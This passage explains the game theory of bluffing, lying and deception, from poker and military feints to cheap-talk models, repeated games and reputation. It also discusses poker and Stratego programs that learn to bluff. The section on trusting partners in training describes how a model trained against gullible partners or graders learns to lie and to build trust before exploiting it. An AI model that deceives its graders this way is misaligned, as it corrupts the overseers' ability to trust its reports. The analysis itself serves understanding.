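The same reasoning applies outside card games. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) models an attacker who divides one unit of force between two fronts and knows which front matters more. The defender has an equal force to divide, and sees only an imperfect report of where the larger attacking force has gone. The attacker's payoff at each front is the attacking force there minus the defending force, weighted by the front's importance. Sending troops to the less important front is a costly signal, because they cannot fight at the more important one.

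Suppose only one front matters and the reports are almost always right about where the larger force is. An attacker who always sends everything to the real target meets the entire defending force and gains nothing. An attacker who always feints, sending slightly more than half to the other front, does no better, because the defender learns to defend the front that was not reported. In equilibrium the attacker randomises between a full attack and a feint, and the defender sends three quarters of its force to the reported front. A full attack then gains 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. A feint leaves just under 1/2 at the real target against a defending force of 1/4, so it also gains about 1/4.

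When reports are unreliable, the attacker doesn't need to randomise and can simply make a small feint every time. In the extreme case, a tiny diversion makes the reports useless, so the defender splits its force evenly and the attacker earns 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Hendricks and McAfee put the Normandy landings in this second class.

Their model also shows that the earlier argument that Germany should have ignored the fake invasion army holds only for messages that take no resources to send. If a defender ignored feints that used real troops, the attacker would stop making them, and the reports would become reliable again. Some of the Allied deception took few resources, such as the inflatable tanks near Dover, but the Allies also dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy. Nineteen German divisions stayed at Calais after D-Day. By Sobel's definitions, the randomised feints, like bets on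 weak hands, are bluffs but not lies.

#### Slow-playing

A poker player can also mislead by checking a strong hand, which players call slow-playing and Kuhn called underbidding. Von Neumann and Morgenstern coined the term "inverted signalling" for games like poker, in which players want a weak hand to look strong and a strong hand to look weak.

In the one-bet game, slow-playing a winning hand has no benefit, because a check ends the hand and wins 1 chip, while a bet wins an average of 5/3. In Kuhn's game, the second player can still bet after a pass, so a first player who passes with a King may get a bet from an opponent holding a Jack. A first player who never bluffs relies entirely on this and passes every King at first. Kuhn shows that the first player must pass every King at first if the bet is between one and two antes.

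Passing a King is deceptive in Sobel's sense. Suppose the first player passes every card and the second player holds a Queen. A pass then leaves the chance that the first player has a King at 1/2. A bet would have to raise it to 3/4, because calling one time in three is a best reply only at that probability. When the first player does have a King, passing therefore leaves the second player further from the truth than betting would. So although the first player in Kuhn's original game can play optimally without betting Jacks, every optimal strategy for that player either bets some Jacks or passes some Kings, and most do both.

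Whether slow-playing a King counts as a bluff is less clear. Sobel classes the equivalent move in a model of auctions as a bluff. But a bluff is a signal the sender would not choose if the receiver knew the truth, and an opponent who knew about the King would never put in another chip. Betting and passing would then each win one chip, so the first player would have no reason to avoid passing.

### How programs find bluffs

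Programs can learn to bluff without anyone telling them what a bluff is. Many of the best poker programs use counterfactual regret minimisation, a method dating from 2007. The program plays the game repeatedly and, at each decision, records how much more or less each available action would have earned than its current strategy did (Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg, 2025, *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*). This difference is the action's regret. In the standard version, the program then chooses actions in proportion to their accumulated positive regret.

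The one-bet game shows how this produces bluffs. Suppose the program plays both sides, always bets winners, and begins by bluffing with half of the losers and calling half of the bets. With a losing hand, a bet earns 1 − 3/2 = −0.5 on average and a check earns −1. The current mixture averages −0.75, so the regret is 0.25 for betting and −0.25 for checking. Calling also does better than folding, so in the second round the program bluffs with every loser and calls every bet. A bluff now loses 2, which is 1 more than a check would lose. The accumulated regrets are 0.25 for betting and 0.75 for checking, so in the third round the program bluffs with a quarter of the losers. The rate keeps changing, but its average over all rounds approaches 1/3. The calculation uses only chips won and lost, with no term for honesty or for what the opponent believes.

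In 2015 this approach gave Cepheus, a program for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, a near-perfect equilibrium strategy (*SpinGPT*, 2025). Even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand against it. Libratus, a successor that combined the method with search, then beat professionals at the version without fixed bet sizes. It often bet far more than the pot, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how this left its opponents struggling to decide whether it was bluffing. The one-bet game suggests why such large bets are hard to judge. With an ante of 1 and a bet of 10, five of every eleven optimal bets are bluffs, so even an expert who knows the strategy can do little better than guess. In 2019 Pluribus, which used self-play and search, beat professionals at six-player hold'em, although one top professional finished about even.

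To find out whether bluffing depends on the learning method, Začiragić and colleagues trained two agents against each other for 100,000 games of a small poker variant, one with regret minimisation and the other with a standard form of reinforcement learning. Both bluffed in another 100,000 test games. The regret-minimising agent bluffed more often, but opponents folded to about the same share of each agent's bluffs. The researchers conclude that bluffing comes from the game, not the algorithm. The experiment supports this only modestly, because training stopped well short of equilibrium and one of the two measures counted any raise with a weak card as a bluff, which would include mistakes. Kuhn's proof is better evidence because it applies to any method that reaches an optimal strategy.

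#### Stratego

Stratego is a board wargame in which each player arranges 40 pieces whose types the opponent cannot see. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. In 2022, DeepNash, a program from Google DeepMind, won 42 of 50 games against human players, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new game AI is set to be a game changer*. DeepNash bluffed in some of these games. According to Guinness's *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego*, its developers cautioned that words such as "bluff" may refer to mental states it cannot have. Sobel's definition avoids that difficulty because it requires only payoffs and an opponent's beliefs.

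The best human players remained ahead until *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, which learned only by playing against itself. Strong regularisation early in training, relaxed as play improved, kept it from cycling through the same strategies. A second network learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, so the program could test possible moves against likely arrangements before choosing one.

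Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him. The result is a good test of the program's randomisation because he could have exploited a fixed habit of bluffing too much or too little. Sokota and colleagues also built a version for Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces a side and rewards bluffing and sandbagging more than the standard game does. That version won all four of its 50-game series against former world champions.

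An even simpler method worked for Generals.io, an online strategy game that hides much of the map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) rewarded their agent only for winning. After a week of self-play on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

#### Liar's Poker

A bid in Liar's Poker is a statement, unlike a bet in poker. Each player holds a hidden set of digits, and a bid of "four 2s" claims that all the hands together contain at least four 2s. A player who makes a bid they do not believe is therefore lying as well as bluffing. The next player must bid higher or challenge. If everyone else challenges, the bidder may let the bid stand or, once, replace it with a higher one. The bidder wins 1 unit from each opponent if the final bid is correct and loses 1 unit to each if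 it is wrong.

In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues trained a program called Solly by self-play on small versions of the game, using DeepNash's learning method. Its human opponents had played for high stakes on Wall Street in the 1980s and 1990s. Solly won 48 per cent of 100 two-player hands with three digits each, 55 per cent with five digits each, and 54 per cent against two humans at once. These samples are too small to show that either side was better. In the three-player game, Solly won an average of 0.17 units per hand, with a standard error of 0.15.

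Solly replaced its own challenged bid in about 33 per cent of three-player hands, while each human did so in about 8 per cent. Dewey and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Solly bluffed more, and note that experienced players had not thought this was the best way to play. The difference in bluffing is probably smaller than these figures suggest, though, because a player with a strong hand also has good reason to bid again.

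Solly's frequent bluffing also does not show that optimal play requires so many bluffs, because Solly had not reached equilibrium. When Dewey and colleagues trained new agents specifically to beat a fixed copy of Solly in the three-player game, the agents won about 0.25 units per hand, down from about 1 unit against an early version. With three players, even an equilibrium strategy would lack the guarantee it has in two-player zero-sum games, because the other two players can change their play in ways that hurt the third. Solly learned to bid again because that worked against copies of itself, and the habit held up against seven experienced humans.

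## Why free talk rarely forces false statements, and how gullible listeners change that

A bid in Liar's Poker can directly win or lose money for the player who makes it, but most statements have no such direct effect. Game theorists call a message cheap talk when it affects payoffs only through what the receiver does after hearing it. When receivers are rational, cheap talk always allows lies but seldom requires them. If receivers are gullible, lying can be the sender's only optimal choice in the same games.

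### Ignored and relabelled messages

Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores every message. The messages carry no information, so the receiver loses nothing by ignoring them, and the sender then gains nothing by making them informative. Nobody is deceived, but many of the messages can still be lies. Sobel points out that if the sender makes the same definite claim in every state, the claim is false in all states but one.

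Players can also swap the meanings of messages. Suppose only the hider sees how a tossed coin lands, and both players gain if the guesser names the right side. The hider could say "tails" for heads and "heads" for tails, and a guesser who knew this would reverse each statement. The guesser would then always be right, even though every statement was a lie. Sobel proves that players can relabel the messages of any cheap-talk equilibrium without changing what anyone does or earns. An equilibrium with lies is therefore not evidence that a game rewards lying.

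Whether players can avoid lying depends partly on what the rules let them say. Suppose the players' interests are opposed, so the hider wants the guesser to be wrong. If the hider may stay silent, staying silent in every round is an equilibrium without lies. If the hider must say either "heads" or "tails", half of the hider's statements are false in every equilibrium. These lies deceive nobody, because in equilibrium the guesser can learn nothing from the hider's statements. The hider must therefore say "heads" just as often when the coin shows tails as when it shows heads, and a statement unrelated to a fair coin is false half the time.

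### A biased adviser

Advisers usually share some of their listeners' interests but not all. The standard model, known as the Crawford–Sobel model, comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). The sender observes a number, called the state, and sends the receiver a message. The receiver then chooses an action. In the most widely used version, the state is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the action to match the state and loses the square of any difference between them. The sender wants the action to exceed the state by a fixed amount, called the bias, and loses the square of the distance from that target.

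Suppose the bias is 0.1. The sender cannot credibly report the exact state, because if the receiver believed such reports, a sender who saw 0.31 would say 0.41. Sobel and Crawford showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect divides the range of states into intervals and reveals only which interval the state is in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof that these equilibria exist in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, without changing the theorem.

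Suppose there are two intervals that meet at *x*. A receiver who knows only the interval does best to choose its midpoint, so the two actions are *x*/2 and (1 + *x*)/2. A sender who sees exactly *x* must be indifferent between them, or senders just to one side of the boundary would switch messages. That sender's target, *x* + 0.1, must therefore be halfway between the actions:

*x* + 0.1 = *x*/2 + 1/4, so *x* = 0.3.

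The receiver chooses 0.15 after the lower message and 0.65 after the higher one. Each is 0.25 away from the boundary sender's target of 0.4.

This is the most informative equilibrium. Each interval must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias. Kartik (2008) restates this rule in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. With a bias of 0.1, three intervals do not fit between 0 and 1, because their total length would be more than 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. A bias of 0.05 allows up to three intervals, and a bias of 0.01 allows up to seven. With a bias of 1/4 or more, the sender can convey no information.

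The sender can honestly report which of the two intervals contains the state by saying "the state is below 0.3" or "the state is above 0.3". Sobel shows that truthful messages can produce every equilibrium outcome of the Crawford–Sobel model, as long as the language has a message for each interval. The same holds in other cheap-talk games if the sender always sends the same message in a given state.

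The result is less convincing when the sender randomises, like the mechanic who calls half of the sound cars faulty. Sobel extends it to these cases by adding statements of probability to the language, so that the mechanic could say "this car has a one in three chance of being sound". But a mechanic who says this while knowing that the car is sound is hardly being truthful. Sobel is inclined to say that a forecaster who reports a 5 per cent chance of rain, knowing that it is 95 per cent, is lying.

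Outcomes in the Crawford–Sobel model do not require deception either, because no other message would leave the receiver closer to the truth. A sender who sees 0.2 can say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and "above 0.3" would make the receiver rule out the true state.

This argument assumes that the receiver would interpret any unused message as one of the two in use. Suppose instead that the receiver would believe "the state is exactly 0". A sender who sees 0 could then reveal the truth, but the receiver would choose 0, which is 0.1 below the sender's target. If the sender says "below 0.3", the receiver chooses 0.15, only 0.05 above the target. So the sender still says "below 0.3", and this now counts as deceptive even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

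A truthful message can lead the receiver to a worse decision than a lie would. A sender who sees 0.31 wants an action of 0.41. The receiver chooses 0.65 if told "above 0.3" and 0.15 if told "below 0.3". The first misses the sender's target by 0.24 and the second by 0.26, so the sender truthfully says "above 0.3". The receiver loses 0.34², or about 0.116. If the sender had lied, the receiver would have lost 0.16², or about 0.026.

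The true message therefore does damage in Sobel's sense, as it does for every state between 0.3 and 0.4. It is not deception by his definition, because the lie would have made the receiver rule out the true state. He suggests, however, that when states have a natural order, beliefs could count as more accurate if they favour states near the true one. By that standard, the sender at 0.31 deceives the receiver by telling the truth.

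The receiver could avoid this damage by ignoring the sender and always choosing 0.5, but would then lose 0.083 on average, compared with 0.031 in the two-message equilibrium. The sender would also do better if the receiver always knew the state, losing only 0.01 on average instead of 0.041 in this equilibrium. A biased adviser with a rational listener would therefore gain from being unable to lie.

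### Shared interests

If the bias is 0, the sender can report the exact state and the receiver can believe it. Sobel proves more generally that no equilibrium message does damage in games where sender and receiver always get the same payoff. Any message that led the receiver to a better action would also be better for the sender, so the sender would have sent it. Deception can still occur in these games, but it cannot lower the receiver's payoff.

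This does not guarantee good communication. Two players who would both gain from a right guess can remain in a babbling equilibrium, where the guess is right only half the time, because neither can improve the result alone.

A limited vocabulary can also give players with shared interests a reason to say more than they know. Suppose a sender is 90 per cent sure that a coin shows heads but can say only "it's heads", "it's tails" or "it's one or the other". Both players do better if the sender says "it's heads". Sobel calls this a lie, although the sender thinks it is probably true. If the sender could also say "it's probably heads", there would be no need to overstate.

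Receivers often do not know whether a sender shares their interests. Sobel discusses a model by Morgan and Stocken in which some senders are unbiased and others want a higher action than the receiver does. The unbiased senders make everyone's messages more believable, which gives the biased ones more opportunity to deceive. The receiver knows that biased senders exist and allows for them, so the receiver's trust is not naive.

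### When lying has a price

Many lies have a downside for the liar. A taxpayer may be fined after an audit, a manager has to spend time falsifying accounts, and many people dislike lying. Kartik adds this to the Crawford–Sobel model by reducing the sender's payoff more for bigger lies. The sender then reveals more information, but through false statements.

Keep the bias at 0.1 and let a claim of *m* when the state is *t* cost the sender (*m* − *t*)². In Kartik's equilibrium, the claim exceeds the state by

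0.1 × (1 − *e*^(−10*m*)),

which is very close to 0.1 except for the lowest states. A sender who sees 0.5 claims 0.6, and the receiver subtracts 0.1 and chooses 0.5. The sender gains nothing by exaggerating a little more, because the extra cost would cancel the benefit of a higher action. Telling the truth would also be a mistake, because the receiver would take a claim of 0.5 for an exaggerated 0.4.

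Claims cannot go above 1, so senders who see a state above about 0.86 all claim 1, and the receiver responds with about 0.93. Below that point, the receiver works out the state exactly, so the claims are lies but do not deceive. The receiver's average loss is 0.0002, compared with 0.031 under cheap talk.

Relabelling cannot make these claims true, because the cost depends on their accepted meaning. Adding a cost of lying therefore makes false statements unavoidable in this equilibrium, whereas they were optional in the cheap-talk version. At ten times the original cost, the usual exaggeration shrinks to 0.01. At 1/200 of the original cost, there is an equilibrium in which every sender claims that the state is 1, using one of two phrasings that the receiver understands as "below 0.3" and "above 0.3".

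Making lies impossible does not always rule out deception either. If senders can stay silent but cannot lie, receivers normally infer the worst from silence, so senders reveal what they know. But when the receiver is unsure whether the sender has any information, a sender with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. Sobel notes that this silence is deceptive and can be part of the only equilibrium.

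### Listeners who believe what they hear

Crawford gives the example of Henry Blodget, a Merrill Lynch analyst who rated stocks from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell) and gave no internet stock a 4 or 5 between 1999 and 2001. Blodget kept a favourable public rating on one company while disparaging it in emails to colleagues. Only investors who understood the incentives could discount the ratings.

Kartik and colleagues model a market with both credulous and sophisticated investors, in which the state has no upper limit and the analyst cares about the average response. Suppose a quarter of investors are credulous, the state is 5, and the analyst's bias is 0.1, meaning the analyst wants an average response of 5.1. The analyst claims 5.4. Credulous investors choose 5.4, while sophisticated investors subtract the 0.4 exaggeration and choose 5, so the average is 5.1. The exaggeration equals the bias divided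 by the credulous share, so the analyst exaggerates more when fewer investors are credulous.

Credulous listeners can also weaken a sender's incentive to be honest. A financial firm with only rational clients would want to separate its analysts from the business that biases them, because the bias only makes their advice less informative. Kartik and colleagues point out that a firm that can deceive some of its clients may not separate them voluntarily, which gives regulators a reason to require it.

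If every receiver in the Crawford–Sobel model is credulous, a sender who sees 0.31 claims 0.41 and gets exactly the action the sender wants. Telling the truth would lower the sender's payoff by 0.01. Lying is the only best reply in every state below 1, and relabelling is no longer possible because the receiver's response to each word is fixed.

The table compares the average losses with a bias of 0.1, assuming that claims cannot exceed 1.

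| | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver ignores messages | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Two-message equilibrium | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Receiver always knows the state | 0 | 0.010 |
| Credulous receiver, lying sender | 0.009 | 0.0003 |

The credulous receiver loses less than the rational receiver does in the two-message equilibrium because believing everything lets the sender choose the action, and a sender with a small bias chooses fairly well. With a bias of 0.4, the credulous receiver would lose 0.117 on average and would do better to ignore the sender.

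Gullibility is more dangerous when interests are opposed. In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2003) studies this case with senders who announce what they are about to do. In matching pennies, for example, the hider could announce heads or tails before laying the coin. If the guesser ignores the announcement and guesses at even odds, the hider averages 0 whether the announcement is true or false. If the guesser believes it, the hider wins 1 by lying and loses 1 by telling the truth. If the guesser assumes the opposite, the hider loses 1 by lying and wins 1 by telling the truth.

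Suppose seven of ten guessers ignore the hider's announcements, two believe them and one assumes the opposite. A hider who cannot tell the guessers apart wins an average of (2 − 1)/10 = 0.1 by lying and loses 0.1 by telling the truth. Lying is therefore the unique best reply, even though most of the guessers ignore the announcements.

If disbelievers outnumber believers, the hider should tell the truth, because the disbelievers will be deceived by it. Crawford gives an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which the general Kongming lights campfires along the road where he is waiting in ambush. His enemy Cao Cao assumes the fires are a trick, takes that road and is caught.

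The guessers in this example never adjust to the hider's behaviour. Crawford's model also includes sophisticated players, who know how common each type is and respond accordingly. When sophisticated players are common enough, the announcements don't affect the result. When they are rare, sophisticated senders use whichever message deceives the most common type of unsophisticated receiver.

Experiments suggest that people are partly gullible. Crawford describes one by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which senders saw a state from 1 to 5 and sent a number from the same range. With a bias of 2, the only equilibria are babbling ones, in which receivers ignore the messages and choose 3. In practice, senders exaggerated but still sent higher numbers when the state was higher, and receivers trusted them more than they should have. With no bias, senders told the truth and receivers believed them.

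Crawford explains these results by supposing that people reason only a few steps ahead. Some senders expect receivers to believe them, so they report the state plus the bias. Some receivers anticipate this and subtract the bias, and some senders anticipate the subtraction and add the bias twice. He expects such behaviour mainly in unfamiliar situations, because even very simple learners can reach an equilibrium with enough repetition under stable conditions.

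### Trusting partners in training

A training partner with frozen parameters cannot learn in this way. Suppose a developer trains a model as the sender in the Crawford–Sobel game, with a bias of 0.1 and a frozen partner that treats whatever number it receives as the true state. The highest-scoring policy adds 0.1 to every state, up to the maximum claim of 1. This policy lies almost every time, even though all of the game's equilibrium outcomes can be reached without false statements.

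Mixing trusting partners with others who ignore messages does not remove this incentive to lie. In the example with ten guessers, lying earned only 0.1 per round instead of 1, but it was still the only best reply. Training may take longer to find a smaller advantage, but it still rewards lying.

Letting the partner learn changes the incentive. Once the partner learns to subtract 0.1, the model gains by adding 0.2, and the two may continue until most claims are near the top of the scale and convey little. If the partner then stops listening, every message earns the same score, whether true or false, so the reward would not remove a habit of lying that the model had already learned.

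A partner that learns between rounds also gives the sender a reason to build trust before exploiting it. A grader that accepts a model's account of its own work is a gullible listener too, even if the developer doesn't think of grading as a game.

A trusting partner does not always encourage lying. If the developer set the bias to 0 and kept the same frozen partner, reporting the exact state would be the only optimal policy.

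## Concealing and misdirecting over repeated play

When a player meets the same opponent many times, using private information may win more in the current round, but the opponent can learn from the move and play better in the next. How much of the information to use depends on the payoffs, and in some games the best long-run strategy includes misleading the opponent.

### Two payoff tables and one informed player

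Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this problem in the 1960s. According to the publisher's description of Aumann's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1995), their research started from uncertainty about another side's arsenal and soon covered repeated competition in general. In their model, chance selects one of two payoff tables, A or B, and only one player learns which. In every round, the informed player picks a row and the opponent picks a column. Both see the choices, but the opponent does not see the payoff. The game is zero-sum, and the players care about their long-run average payoff.

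Let *p* be the probability the opponent assigns to table A. If the informed player ignores the information, the players are in effect playing an average of the tables, weighted by *p* and 1 − *p*. The value of that averaged game, *u*(*p*), is what the informed player can guarantee while revealing nothing.

Aumann and Maschler proved that the value of the repeated game is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below *u*. A concave function never dips below a straight line joining two points on its graph. This smallest one has the shape of a string stretched tight over the graph of *u* from one end to the other. The informed player should hide everything where the string touches the graph, but does better by revealing something where the string runs above it.

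Renault's (2018) encyclopedia article, also titled *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, gives the proof. By choosing how often to make each move under each table, the informed player can shift the opponent's belief to any set of values that average to the original *p*. The informed player can then ignore the information and earn *u* at the new belief. Averaging *u* over the possible new beliefs gives a point on a line between points of the graph, and the string marks the highest such point.

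The informed player cannot do better because the opponent's beliefs cannot keep changing. With two equally likely tables, Renault's bound implies that the two probabilities together change by at most 1/√*T* per round on average over *T* rounds, which is 0.1 over 100 rounds and 0.01 over 10,000. Once beliefs have almost settled, the informed player is revealing almost nothing and so earns about *u* at the settled belief. The opponent can enforce this limit without knowing the informed player's strategy, by dividing play into long blocks, playing each block optimally as if it were the whole game, and forgetting it when it ends.

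The next table gives three of Aumann and Maschler's examples. A slash separates the top and bottom rows of each payoff table. The last three columns show the informed player's long-run average payoff when the payoff tables are equally likely.

| Table A | Table B | Hide everything | Reveal everything | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 / 0 0 | 0 0 / 0 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 0 / 0 −1 | −1 0 / 0 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
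| 4 0 2 / 4 0 −2 | 0 4 −2 / 0 4 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first game, *u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*), which is already concave. In a single round, the informed player should play top in table A and bottom in table B, for an average of 1/2. But those moves reveal the table, and from then on the opponent can choose the column that gives the informed player 0. If the informed player instead chooses each row with probability 1/2, whichever table is real, they average 1/4 per round indefinitely. This conceals the table without deceiving the opponent by Sobel's definition, because both rows leave the opponent's belief at 1/2 and no other move would have brought it closer to the truth.

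The second game reverses the signs, so *u*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*) and the string runs flat at 0. Playing top in table A and bottom in table B avoids every loss. These moves reveal the table to the opponent at once, but the opponent cannot exploit this. A player who hid the table would lose 1/4 per round.

#### Pointing to the wrong table

In the third game, the informed player earns nothing by either hiding or revealing which table is real. An opponent who knows it is table A chooses the middle column, and one who knows it is table B chooses the left. An opponent who has learned nothing chooses the right column, where the 2s and −2s cancel.

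The informed player does better by giving a fairly reliable signal of which table is real. At the start, the player chooses a row and keeps to it for the whole game. If table A is real, the player chooses top with probability 3/4 and bottom with probability 1/4, and if table B is real, these probabilities are reversed. An opponent who sees top should therefore give table A a probability of 3/4. The opponent would then lose an average of 3 by playing left, 1 by playing middle, and 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2 = 1 by playing right. The same holds after bottom, with left and middle exchanged. The informed player therefore averages at least 1 whatever the opponent does.

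The player can guarantee less at any other level of reliability. A player who points to the real table with probability *q*, where *q* is at least 1/2, can guarantee only the smaller of 4*q* − 2 and 4 − 4*q*. This is 0.4 both when *q* is 0.6, because the opponent has learned too little, and when *q* is 0.9, because the opponent has learned too much.

*u* reaches 1 only at beliefs of 1/4 and 3/4, so every strategy that guarantees 1 must bring the opponent's belief to one of those values in the long run. In a quarter of games, it must leave the opponent giving the real table a chance of only 1/4, when the other row would have raised that chance to 3/4. Guaranteeing 1 therefore requires deception, even though no one speaks or bets.

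As with a poker bluff, the misleading row does not have to earn more than the honest one. Suppose that after each row the opponent splits evenly between the two columns that lose the least. In table A, top then earns (0 + 2)/2 = 1, and bottom earns (4 − 2)/2 = 1. Misdirection helps because it stops the opponent from fully trusting the honest signal.

These results assume patient players who see every move. Anderson and Smith (2013), in *Dynamic Deception*, make the players impatient and let the uninformed side observe the informed player's activity only through noise. They calculate how long the informational advantage lasts, and in their model the informed player sometimes gives up some payoff to obscure that activity further. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) consider other long-run scoring rules that no finite number of rounds can affect. Under these rules, the informed player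 can still guarantee the height of the string, but the game may have no value, so the opponent may be unable to hold the informed player to that amount.

### Honest until betrayal pays

A player may also hide what kind of player they are. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. Giving accurate information builds a reputation, and at some point the informant may benefit from using that reputation to deceive.

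Suppose an adviser sees a coin toss and reports it to a listener, who then guesses the result. They play twice, for a stake of 1 the first time and 5 the second. The listener wins the stake with a right guess and loses it with a wrong one. Sixty per cent of advisers are friends, who always tell the truth. The rest are enemies, who gain whatever the listener loses.

An enemy who lies in the first report wins 1, but the listener then sees the coin and ignores the second report, so the total is 1. An enemy who tells the truth first loses 1, keeps the listener's trust and wins 5 by lying in the second report, for a total of 4, so every enemy waits until then to lie. The listener can work this out and should still believe the second report, because it is true 60 per cent of the time.

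If both stakes were 1, waiting would earn an enemy nothing overall and lying at once would earn 1. Waiting is better only if the second stake is more than twice the first. It is also less attractive when friends are scarce. If only 40 per cent of advisers were friends and every enemy waited, most second reports would be lies, and the listener would stop believing them. In equilibrium, a third of the enemies lie in the first round, and the listener follows an adviser's second report only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses at random, so lying at once and waiting both earn an enemy 1.

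The enemy's first report is true but deceptive about the enemy's motives, which a lie would have exposed. Anyone who checked only the reports' accuracy would find nothing wrong until the stake was large.

#### A reputation nobody tests

A player can also build a reputation for toughness. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, analyze a monopolist who faces a series of possible competitors, one in each of, say, 100 markets. A competitor who stays out earns 0. One who enters earns 1/2 if the monopolist accepts it and loses 1/2 if the monopolist starts a price war. The monopolist earns 2 when a competitor stays out, 0 from accepting entry and −1 from fighting.

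If everyone knows these payoffs, backward induction implies that the monopolist never fights an entrant. It will accept the last entrant because there are no later ones to frighten off. Fighting the one before would then achieve nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier market. All 100 enter and the monopolist earns nothing. Reinhard Selten called this the chain-store paradox, since one might expect the monopolist to fight early entrants to frighten off later ones.

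Kreps and Wilson make the competitors slightly unsure of the monopolist's payoffs. Suppose the competitors think there is a 10 per cent chance that the monopolist is "strong", meaning that it profits from fighting. A weak monopolist would now fight any early entrant, because accepting one would reveal its weakness and invite the rest to enter. Knowing this, the first 97 competitors stay out, and the weak monopolist collects 194.

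The third-last competitor does enter, and a weak monopolist fights it with probability 1/3. Of ten monopolists, the one strong one and three of the nine weak ones would fight, so a fight raises the probability that the monopolist is strong from 1/10 to 1/4. That is just enough to make the next competitor indifferent between entering and staying out, and the competitor stays out half the time. A weak monopolist that fights loses 1 now and gains an average of 1 later, so it is willing to randomise.

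A weak monopolist that fights a challenger is bluffing, but two times in three it gives in to its first challenger, having already earned 194 without a fight. Competitors stayed out of the first 97 markets because they correctly expected it to bluff if challenged, so an observer would find no deceptive move in those markets.

### Opponents who know only averages

The listener and the competitors in these examples understand the strategies they face. *Towards a Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005) instead studies people whose knowledge is accurate but too coarse for the situation.

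They illustrate this with the Grimms' tale of the wolf and the seven young kids. The kids' mother tells them to recognise the wolf by his rough voice and black feet. This is a good test in general, but the kids tell the wolf through the door what they are checking. He then softens his voice and whitens his paw with flour, and they let him in.

Their numerical example is a zero-sum game that two players play twice. The entries are the row player's winnings.

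| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5 | 3 |
| Middle | 0 | 7 |
| Bottom | 5.5 | 0 |

Two fully rational players would use the same mixed strategies in both rounds, and the row player would win a total of 70/9, or about 7.8. Now suppose half of row players are simple and always play top, while the other half are shrewd and play top in the first round and middle in the second. The column player knows how often each kind plays each row, but only as an average over both rounds.

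The column player starts with left, and a shrewd row player wins 5 with top. Bottom would have won 5.5, so the shrewd player gives up half a point to look simple. This works because the column player believes that simple players always choose top and shrewd ones choose it half the time. Seeing top raises the column player's estimate of the probability that the row player is simple from 1/2 to 2/3. In fact both kinds always open with top, so the estimate should have stayed at 1/2.

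The column player now expects top again with probability 5/6. Playing left would lose 4.17 on average and playing right only 3.67, so the column player chooses right. The shrewd player switches to middle and wins 7, for a total of 12. The column player loses 10 on average across the two kinds of opponent, though the equilibrium strategy would have limited the loss to 7.8. The shrewd player's plan would win only 3 against a column player who could tell the rounds apart.

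This meets even the strict definition of deception that Kartik and colleagues use, because the column player's belief is false, not just imprecise. It also shows how someone can lose by trying to exploit an opponent. The column player could always have played the equilibrium strategy, but a faulty inference made another choice look better. The published version, Ettinger and Jehiel's *A Theory of Deception* (2010), finds a deceptive tactic in bargaining that is hard to explain if everyone is fully rational.

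### Opponents who count past moves

Many learning programs have even less information about their opponents. They count past actions and respond to the totals. Ahmadi and colleagues study how much a player can gain by manipulating those counts. Most of their results concern an opponent who always chooses the action that would have earned the most against all of the player's past moves. This rule is sensible when the player draws each move from the same fixed probabilities, but it does poorly against a player who knows the rule. The "deception bonus" is how much more a planned sequence of moves earns than the best announced strategy.

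One of their games is matching pennies with a third option for the guesser, who may sit out a round for a tiny payment. With an announced strategy, the hider can earn at most 0, by laying heads and tails with equal probability. But suppose the hider alternates, starting with tails. In round 1 the guesser says heads, by a fixed rule for ties, and is wrong. Tails is then ahead in the count, so the guesser says tails in round 2, but the hider lays heads. In round 3 the count is level, so the guesser sits out while the hider lays tails. That puts tails ahead again, so the guesser says tails in round 4 and is wrong again. Rounds 3 and 4 then repeat. The hider wins 51 of the first 100 rounds, and the gain over the announced strategy keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

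The guesser accurately counts heads and tails, which come up equally often, but ignores their order. Anyone who noticed that they alternate could win every round.

In other games, a player gains nothing by concealing or misdirecting. In one, the opponent has an action that is better for it whatever the player does, so it takes that action every time. The opponent's other action could earn the player 10, but no history of moves will lead the opponent to choose it. The player can therefore earn at most 1 per round, and would earn the same after announcing the strategy in advance.

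Planning ahead can raise a player's payoff without deception. In another of the games, taking the best immediate payoff each time earns 1 per round, while alternating between a worthless move and a profitable one can average 5. Ahmadi and colleagues use the game to show that shortsighted play can be far from optimal. But a player who announced a plan to make the profitable move just under half the time would average almost 5, so almost none of the gain requires deception.

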